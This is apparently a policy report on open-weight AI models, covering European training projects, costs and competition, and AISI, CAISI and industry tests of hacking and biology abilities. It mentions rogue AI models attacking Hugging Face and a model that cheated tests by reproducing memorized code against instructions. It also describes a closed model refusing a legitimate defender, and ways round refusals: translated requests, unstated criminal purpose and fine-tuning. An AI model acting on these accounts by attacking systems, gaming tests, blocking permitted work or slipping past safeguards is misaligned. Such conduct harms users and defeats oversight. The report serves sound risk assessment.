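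OpenEuroLLM is more international than Apertus. Its 20 partners include universities, companies and computing centres, and Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* gives the total budget as €37.4 million, which averages less than €2 million per partner. The EU provides €20.65 million of the total, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*.

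The project has to apply for computer time separately. In December 2025 it received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four European public supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). The machines are in different countries and use different chips, so the engineers had to write software that works on all of them. In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), Hajič still described getting enough computing for the final models as a significant challenge.

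The first year produced datasets, a shared catalogue of training data and small experimental models. In March 2026 the consortium hoped to release a model with 8 billion weights "by next summer". The first official model, Prelude 9B, came out on 2 December. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* reports that it has 9.1 billion weights and was trained on about 10 trillion fragments of text in 36 languages. The rule of thumb from the first section puts its training compute at 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twelfth of what the larger Apertus used. About 80% of the text is English, a surprisingly high share for a project about European languages.

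Researchers can already learn a lot from Prelude, which is released under Apache 2.0 with its code, training logs and intermediate weights. The data for the last phase of training is still to come, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). A ministry cannot yet do much with the model, because it only continues text, cannot hold a conversation and has no safeguards. Its makers warn against using it as a chatbot. Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi* reports that they expect to release a further-trained version within weeks.

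Europe is also spreading its effort over several projects. The EuroLLM team has a grant of 2 million GPU-hours on the Jupiter supercomputer in Germany, according to the University of Edinburgh. In June 2026 the European Commission chose another consortium, EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion weights (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). If computing is the bottleneck, four separate supercomputer allocations will probably produce a weaker model than one large allocation would, although some competition is useful and the projects share data.

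### Starting from someone else's weights

Adapting an existing model avoids most of this expense. The team picks a base model and continues its training on local text, usually mixed with some English and code to preserve its existing abilities. The team then fine-tunes the model on questions and answers in the local language and tests it against the original.

AI Singapore, the national programme that also helped to serve Apertus, does this for its SEA-LION models. It built the first ones from scratch in 2023, then based later ones on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3. That version has 32 billion weights and was trained further on about 100 billion fragments of Southeast Asian text. In Japan, the company Abeja adapted an earlier Qwen model of the same size, and the online retailer Rakuten built its much larger Rakuten AI 3.0 on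 DeepSeek V3. GENIAC, a Japanese government programme that subsidises computing, supported both companies.

Even the European Commission, which funds OpenEuroLLM, has built on an existing model. In July 2026, its translation department released a model for EU institutions based on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, according to Slator.

These teams save much computing. By the same rule of thumb, the extra training for SEA-LION took about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, while training the larger Apertus took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 350 times as much. They also start with a better model. Even before adaptation, Qwen3.5 beats Apertus on every test in the table above. If the aim is a good service in Thai or Japanese next year, adapting an existing model is almost certainly the better choice.

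But the adapters also inherit several things from the base model:

- **Its flaws.** DeepSeek's models tend to avoid Tiananmen Square or repeat the Chinese government's line on it, and more Japanese text does not necessarily change that. Without the original training data, the new team cannot easily find out where a fault came from.
- **Its way of splitting up text.** Most models cut less common languages into more fragments than English, which makes them slower and more expensive to use. OpenEuroLLM designed its own method for European languages. An adapter can change the method, but then has to retrain part of the model.
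- **Its licence.** DeepSeek first published V3 under a licence that bans military use and requires anyone who shares an altered version to pass on the ban. It released an update three months later under the MIT licence, which mostly just requires people to keep the copyright notice. A team therefore needs to record exactly which version it started from.
- **Its supplier's plans.** How good the next SEA-LION is depends partly on whether Alibaba keeps publishing Qwen.

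Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, gave this dependence as a reason for the company to train its own small model. He says in ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model* that the company cannot rely on "the generosity of certain labs". SEA-LION's history is more reassuring, because AI Singapore has changed suppliers several times and kept its local data and tests, though it had to pay for extra training each time.

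Training from scratch gives more control, but not complete independence. Apertus 1.5's answers sometimes name another company as its maker, especially in less common languages. Xu and colleagues found nothing in their fine-tuning data that would teach it this. They suspect it learned this from text written by other models, either on the web or in published examples of reasoning. Prelude's makers trained its weights themselves but closely followed the design of Qwen3. Developers who train from scratch can at least search their own training data when something goes wrong, which Abeja and Rakuten cannot do.

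The safety work also differs. A team that trains from scratch has to decide what to leave out of the data, build the safeguards and test for dangerous abilities. A team that adapts an existing model inherits its safeguards but cannot assume that they still work, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them. It should also test in the local language. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most safety research is in English and that translating a harmful request can get around a refusal.

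The law may not require any of this. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. SEA-LION's extra training text amounts to about 0.3% of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. Someone who makes a change that small would have almost no developer duties under EU rules, so a government that funds such work should write the safety tests into the contract.

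## Establishing what sharing is worth

Supporters of open weights claim seven main benefits: lower cost and wider access, adaptation to local needs, control over data and infrastructure, competition, independent scrutiny, safety research, and cyber defence. A government deciding whether to fund or permit a release needs to know how good the evidence is for each benefit and which benefits require the weights themselves. A hosted service, where the model runs on someone else's machines, can provide some of these benefits without giving criminals a copy of the model.

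| Benefit | What a cheap hosted service also provides | What needs downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and access | Most of it | Rival hosts for the same model, which hold its price down |
| Adaptation | Prompts, and fine-tuning within the developer's limits | Long further training on local text |
| Control | Promises about where data goes | Working offline; keeping one version for good |
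| Competition | Rivalry between developers | Rivalry between hosts of the same model |
| Scrutiny | Tests of a model's answers | Tests that others can repeat years later |
| Safety research | Studies of behaviour | Studies of the internals, and of how training changes safeguards |
| Cyber defence | Most of it, if the safeguards let defenders through | Help when the provider refuses, and evidence that stays in-house |

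### The July 2026 statement and the interests behind it

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a group of mostly American technology companies published an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). US officials were then considering restrictions on Chinese models. The signatories begin with the example of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet, and argue that American leadership in AI depends more on using AI in every sector than on having the best model. They say open weights let organisations choose a cheaper model for each job, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one provider.

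They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control after release and altered versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The second half of that answer is weak, because the possibility of someone stealing a closed model is a reason to guard it better and does not by itself favour publishing it.

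The letter of 24 July lists 25 signatories. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 a day later. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reported more than 270 on 3 August.

Most of the signatories would make or save money if more people used open-weight models. NVIDIA sells chips, and *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) notes that wider adoption of AI would increase its sales. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers, Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open models, and Meta and Mistral have published their own. Uber and Spotify presumably want cheaper AI. OpenAI's and Google's motives are harder to explain, since their main models are closed. They signed late,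 according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Both also publish smaller open models.

Several signatories also produce the usage data that people quote in this debate. Hugging Face supplies the download figures, Interconnects AI published Lambert and Brand's analysis of them, and the software company Vercel reports on traffic through its service. Download counts are fairly hard to slant, but estimates that depend on assumptions deserve more caution.

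Closed developers have an equally clear interest in restrictions. If the United States banned Chinese open-weight models, American businesses would lose many of the cheapest alternatives to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic probably has the most to gain. Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from other companies' software to AI models. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) shows that Anthropic received 65% of spending through the gateway in July 2026 for 30% of the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Anthropic's average price per token was 4.4 times everyone else's.

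Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, but acknowledged that one would protect American AI companies from competition. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. These measures would help Anthropic too. The first two would slow its Chinese competitors. The tests would be easier for a closed developer to pass, because it can fix a failure by adding filters to its service, while an open-weight developer cannot rely on such filters.

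Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses. He disagreed about safety because he thinks openness is at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop and to help attackers more than defenders.

### Lower cost and wider access

Open-weight models are much cheaper on average than closed ones. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models on the OpenRouter marketplace cost about six times as much per token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared models with similar test scores and found the open ones 90% cheaper. Any company can host an open model, so competition pushes the price close to the cost of computing.

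Yet closed models still handled 80% of the tokens in Nagle and Yue's data. They looked for cases where a customer chose a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and scored better on standard tests. If all these customers had switched, the savings would have equalled 57 to 80% of OpenRouter's revenue. Nagle and Yue scaled this up to the whole market to get their main estimate of $24.8 billion in savings for 2025.

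The estimate is probably too high. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, and customers may have had good reasons to pay more, such as reliability or the cost of rebuilding their software. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they could not separate these reasons. Nagle also works at the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter.

Customers have since moved a lot of work to open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) calculates that closed models from the four leading US developers fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July. On Vercel's gateway, the share of four Chinese open-weight developers rose from 11% in April to 36% in July, but they received only 8.6% of spending. Customers seem to use open models mainly for large amounts of cheap work. Both services attract customers who can easily switch models,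 so neither figure should be taken to represent the whole market.

Published weights are not the only route to cheap access, however. Taboga compares prices and speeds from July 2026, including what it cost to put each model through the same large set of tests:

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the full set of tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
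| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3's price per token was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it wrote longer answers, so testing it cost only 29% less. Grok 4.5, a closed model, was the cheapest of the five to test. Developers of closed models may keep some prices low because they compete with open models, though prices alone can't prove this.

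It is less clear how many new users low prices bring in. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 10% price cut increases use by slightly more than 10%. Their estimate is probably more reliable, because the OpenRouter study compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better.

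There is even less evidence on poorer countries. Özcan and colleagues cite a report in which GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as in 2023. The number of contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America rose sharply, but GitHub linked this only indirectly to open AI tools.

### Competition between developers and between hosts

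Nagle and Yue found that open models typically matched the leading closed models' test scores within three to six months. Customers could therefore expect a second supplier fairly soon after a new ability appeared.

Share prices give a rough idea of which companies this competition affects. When DeepSeek's R1 drew attention in January 2025, NVIDIA lost 17% of its value because investors thought AI might need fewer chips. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, NVIDIA fell by 4.6%, but two companies that also publish open-weight models fell further: MiniMax by 17.1% and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, by 35.1%. Taboga does not treat these falls as effects of the releases, since company results and a war were also moving the markets. Still, they fit the idea that K3 mainly threatened other companies selling similar models without a large business around them.

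Competition can also take away the money that pays for training. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* supports open weights, but acknowledges that controlling a closed model gives its provider a strong incentive to invest. An open-weight developer shares the market for its own model with every other host. In July 2026 Moonshot took 2.3% of the spending on Vercel's gateway. K3's licence makes large hosts negotiate with Moonshot, which looks like an attempt to recover some of this income. This requirement also weakens the competition between hosts that keeps prices down.

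Closed developers do not seem to have suffered yet. Taboga estimates that use of the four leading US developers' closed models on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, though their share of total use fell. The greater danger is that open-weight developers earn too little and stop publishing.

### Adaptation to small languages and local needs

People adapt open models on a large scale. Lambert and Brand tracked derivatives, which are models made by altering another model's released weights. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Alibaba's Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024. These counts measure how much people experiment, but not whether the altered models work better.

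A government also may not need an adapted model. General models keep improving, and Google's Gemma beats the Swiss-built Apertus even on questions about Switzerland. Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers.

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) found in *The Use of Open Models in Research* that closed developers allow only limited fine-tuning, and that continued pretraining on large amounts of new text requires the weights. AI Singapore uses continued pretraining to make its SEA-LION models. Weights are therefore most valuable for languages that existing models handle badly. Before paying for any training, a ministry can cheaply check whether the local language is one of these by asking the best hosted models a few hundred questions in it.

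### Control over data and infrastructure

In June 2026, a US order took Claude Fable 5 off the market for about three weeks. It could not have done the same to downloaded weights. Vercel's data show that daily use returned to almost exactly its old level in July, but nine in ten of the teams then using the model had not used it before. Many of the earlier customers had apparently found an alternative and stayed with it.

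A downloaded model does not come with a supplier who is responsible for it. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals and public administrations need documented data handling, audits and someone they can hold liable. Many people also use open models through a hosting provider, so their data goes to an outside company, just as it would with a closed model.

The buyer of an open model can at least choose who hosts it. A hospital can sign a contract with a local company that accepts liability, and later move the same model to another company. If the hospital runs a Chinese model on domestic machines, its prompts never reach the Chinese developer, although its copy will still have any faults that were in the original weights. Developers of closed models can offer to store data in a particular country, but the customer still depends on the developer for the model.

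### Independent scrutiny and safety research

Miller and colleagues provide the best evidence on research. They chose eight families of open models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (2024), and reviewed about 550 papers that mention them. Of these, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. The team then compared them with 137 papers that used closed models, and sorted what the researchers did into eight kinds of use:

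- **Impossible without weights:** continued pretraining, compressing a model, combining models, modifying a model's design, and measuring how well hardware runs it.
- **Mostly needing weights:** fine-tuning, and examining a model's internals.
- **Possible with any model:** prompting, which means giving a model inputs and studying its outputs.

Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing but prompt them. Prompting allows a good deal of independent scrutiny, since an outsider can test a hosted model for errors, bias or dangerous answers. But the developer may later withdraw that version, and then nobody can repeat the test. Safety researchers often also need to examine a model's internals to learn how it arrives at an answer, and to fine-tune it to see whether its safeguards survive.

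However, researchers have not needed the strongest models for this. GPT-2, which was several years old when ChatGPT appeared, accounts for 49 of the 258 papers, and most of the models in the study have between 7 and 70 billion weights. This weakens the case for publishing every new frontier model for research. But some dangerous abilities appear only in stronger models, so results from small ones may not carry over. Closed developers could privately give outside researchers deeper access, but Miller and colleagues note that worries about trade secrets and revenue discourage them.

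The July signatories go further and compare open weights to open-source software, where many people find and repair faults. The comparison works better for finding faults than for repairing them, because weights contain no readable code to correct and old copies stay in use.

### Cyber defence

The clearest documented case is from July 2026, when rogue OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports what Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC about the response. The company first tried to analyse the attack with Claude Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not identify Hugging Face as the defender. The company then switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly".

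This is a single case, and it comes from a company that distributes open models and signed the July letter. The obstacle was Fable 5's refusals, which a closed developer could prevent by approving trusted defenders in advance. But advance approval helps only organisations that applied before the attack, and a small hospital probably would not have. Some victims will also be unwilling or legally unable to send evidence of a break-in to another company.

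An attacker using GLM 5.2 also faces fewer refusals, which anyone estimating the risk of a release has to weigh against the gain for defenders. Amodei worries most about biology, where he thinks a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

### Does openness spread power?

The July signatories want the gains from AI to be "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". That is difficult with Kimi K3, because running it takes eight of the newest chips or about $46,000 a month in rented older ones. The rental comes to more than half a million dollars a year, before salaries. A bank, a ministry or a large university could pay this, but most schools and charities could not. Moonshot itself ran short of computers and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers within days of the launch. Publishing a model of this size mostly gives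 power to companies that already own data centres, although their customers benefit from being able to choose among them.

Small models spread power much further, since anyone with a good laptop can run and alter one. But these too come largely from a few companies. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million downloads of Qwen models in February 2026, more than twice the number for the next eight major developers combined. Concentration looks much lower if you include image tools and other kinds of model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which includes them, attributes 38.7% of Hugging Face downloads to unaffiliated users and only 6.5% to Google, the largest developer. Many people can evidently build and share useful models, but far fewer can supply the large language models that others start from.

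The leading suppliers also change quickly. In January 2025 Meta's models handled 37.4% of the open-model tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data, which covers the ten most-used open models each month. A year later Meta had no models in the top ten, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi together handled 58%. Organisations that had built on Meta's Llama had to switch to a Chinese supplier if they wanted the best open model.

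## Measuring what an open model could do in the wrong hands

Anyone who approves a release or adopts a foreign model needs to estimate how much the model would help a criminal. Most of the public evidence concerns cyberattacks, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in. They cannot safely let a model help make a pathogen, so they mostly test biology and chemistry by asking the model questions. Much of the published testing comes from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST.

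### How evaluators test hacking ability

The simplest tests are short exercises in a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Evaluators can run dozens of them and mark the answers automatically. But a model that does well on separate exercises may still be unable to combine those skills to carry out an attack.

An exploit benchmark examines one part of an attack in more detail. It measures how far a model gets from a known vulnerability (a software flaw) towards a working exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then tries to reach up to 16 milestones,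 from crashing the program to "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The score is the percentage of all milestones reached, so a model can score 30% without producing a complete exploit.

A cyber range is a simulated network with built-in weaknesses. The model starts with access to one machine and has to reach a goal, such as stealing data, on its own. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it. Evaluators usually report the average number of steps a model completes. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done much less than half the work.

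### Why the result depends on the tester's effort

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Evaluators call the work of bringing it out elicitation, and some of it is fairly simple. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. Without the prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

Testers can also allow more attempts, give the model better tools or let it work for longer. They have to deal with refusals too, since a model that declines a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. CAISI arranges for American companies to switch off the filters around their closed models during tests of ability. For open-weight models, retrying is often enough. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's exercises, the testers tried again a few times.

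Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be better at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, to find out how much stronger a criminal could make it. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI did not retrain the open-weight models it compared gpt-oss with (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3), so the comparison, if anything, overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

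AISI and CAISI put less effort into elicitation than this. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do, and CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards removed.

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and had Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 look for them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot what has changed. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, and in a separate test GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory despite an instruction not to. Comparing code with a memorized original would be much less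 useful to a criminal looking for an unknown flaw in an unaltered program.

### How evaluators calculate a lag in months

The easiest way to turn an open model's score into a lag is to find the closed model with about the same score and compare their release dates. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so if it performs like a closed model from that February, it is four months behind.

This works badly when two models do well on different tests, so some evaluators first combine the tests into one scale. CAISI borrows from item response theory, a method for marking exams. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale,

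odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time. The evaluator then plots the scores of the best closed models over time and finds when they reached the open model's score.

The meaning of a lag in months also depends on how fast the closed models are improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of how quickly the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was growing. The November 2025 estimate had it doubling every 8 months, and the February 2026 estimate every 4.7 months. A model four months behind at the faster rate, or seven months behind at the slower rate, can complete tasks about 55% as long as the leader's. A lag can therefore shrink from seven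 months to four without the open model getting any closer to the leader in ability.

### AISI's study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

In July 2026 AISI published its first analysis of this lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested the two open-weight models that looked most likely to lead in hacking. The short exercises covered skills such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites and cryptography. AISI used 70 of its 96 exercises so that it could compare the results with those of older models:

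- 18 that a technically minded person with little security experience could solve
- 25 for someone with one to three years of experience
- 19 for someone with three to ten years
- 8 for experts with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at each exercise and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

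| Open-weight model | Closest match on the short exercises | Lag | Result on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range describes GLM-5.2, but it slightly understates the lag for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Sonnet 4.5 was already seven months old when V4-Pro came out, and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

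The earlier figure comes from internal tests, but CAISI's results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, are consistent with it. K2 Thinking solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5 and 46.9% for Claude Opus 4, which was then more than five months old.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the range until step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the exercise results because it has only a few ranges. The exercises are also limited, because only eight are at expert level.

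The open-weight models were also much cheaper:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full run on the range | $85 | $46 | $85 | $1.19 |
| One exercise that both models in the pair always solved | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help only with tasks that V4-Pro sometimes completes. This comparison uses the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

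AISI warns that the study covers only hacking and does not predict what later open-weight models will do. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. Neither GLM-5.2 nor V4-Pro came close to them.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July 2026, shortly before the weights came out. The table gives the main findings of *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

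| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The official text rounds the first two scores to 32% and 24% and shows the others only in a chart. The decimals and the US average come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

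K3 made some progress on exploits but never completed one, while the US models produced complete exploits for about half the vulnerabilities. K3 did better on the range than its average suggests, because it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. The two most reliable US models completed it in six and seven runs.

K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker can try more than once, and if the true rate is 10%, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

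The testers had switched off the filters around the US models, so the gap in the table shows a difference in ability. It overstates how much more useful the public version of a US model, which has those filters, would be to a criminal. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reached a similar conclusion using a copy of the model that the company ran itself. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open or closed, had completed one. K3 completed none of a harder set of tests that require original research on real software. Irregular thinks K3 has enough hacking knowledge but is less reliable than the best closed models on long tasks.

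The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 is better at general work than at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. This is possible, but it depends on the disputed claim that Moonshot copied Claude on a large scale. Moonshot may instead have put little effort into K3's hacking ability.

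### GLM-5.3 and the disagreement about the lag

Kimi K3 led open-weight models only briefly. In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, whereas GLM-5.2 had completed none.

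Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 was almost as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted in April. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic concludes that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though it can also help defenders. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but CAISI, which has none, also put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the leading US models.

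The research group Epoch AI disagrees. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Here are the main estimates side by side:

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
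| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 (in The Straits Times) | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

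The two estimates of GLM-5.3's lag are probably closer than they look. Four months before its August release was April, when Mythos Preview appeared, and six or seven months before was the start of the year. Epoch AI calculated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in hacking ability. If an open-weight model scores just below Mythos, its closest match may be a closed model released a couple of months earlier, so a small difference in score can add months to the estimated lag.

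The evaluators also use different tests. Epoch combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Anthropic's figure comes from its own tests, and AISI weights short exercises heavily. Irregular's tests, which require long attacks, still show a big gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

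Open models tend to lag further behind closed ones on private tests than on public ones. On a well-known public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On a private CAISI programming test, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%. Developers can tune a model for public tests, deliberately or not, and the questions often end up in the training data. This helps explain why CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be six months behind in general ability.

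Raschka's estimate uses general scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. By the same calculation, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Raschka's estimate is for a single day, 3 December, while Epoch's general estimate is an average over several months. The date matters because the lag grows gradually until someone releases a better open-weight model, then drops suddenly.

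A government that wants to know how long its hospitals have to prepare for better-armed attackers should therefore use a hacking estimate, since the general estimates provide little information about hacking. It should probably plan for about four months, but the hacking estimates cover only the past, and the next open-weight release could arrive sooner.

### Biology and chemistry

The evidence about biological and chemical weapons is weaker. Open-weight models do well on science tests. GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91.4% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level problems in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 92.9% for Mythos Preview. On harder science olympiad problems, the scores were 74.5% and 83.0%. But these tests don't cover dangerous topics, and someone who can answer exam questions may still be unable to do the laboratory work.

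CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer would count the same as real help.

The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. An outside tester who cannot get a closed model's filters switched off may therefore learn less about that model than about the open-weight model it is compared with.

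SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 never refused, whereas in CAISI's tests it turned down most of 30 malicious hacking requests. Those requests openly stated a criminal purpose. The model never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits without stating one, so a criminal can get around the refusals by leaving out the purpose.

Some biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, and people use them to study or design biological molecules. Their developers sometimes leave data about dangerous organisms out of the training set. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested this approach and found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the missing knowledge. It also notes that evaluators had put little effort into drawing out the knowledge in these models. A low score from an unaltered copy is therefore weak evidence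 that the model is safe.

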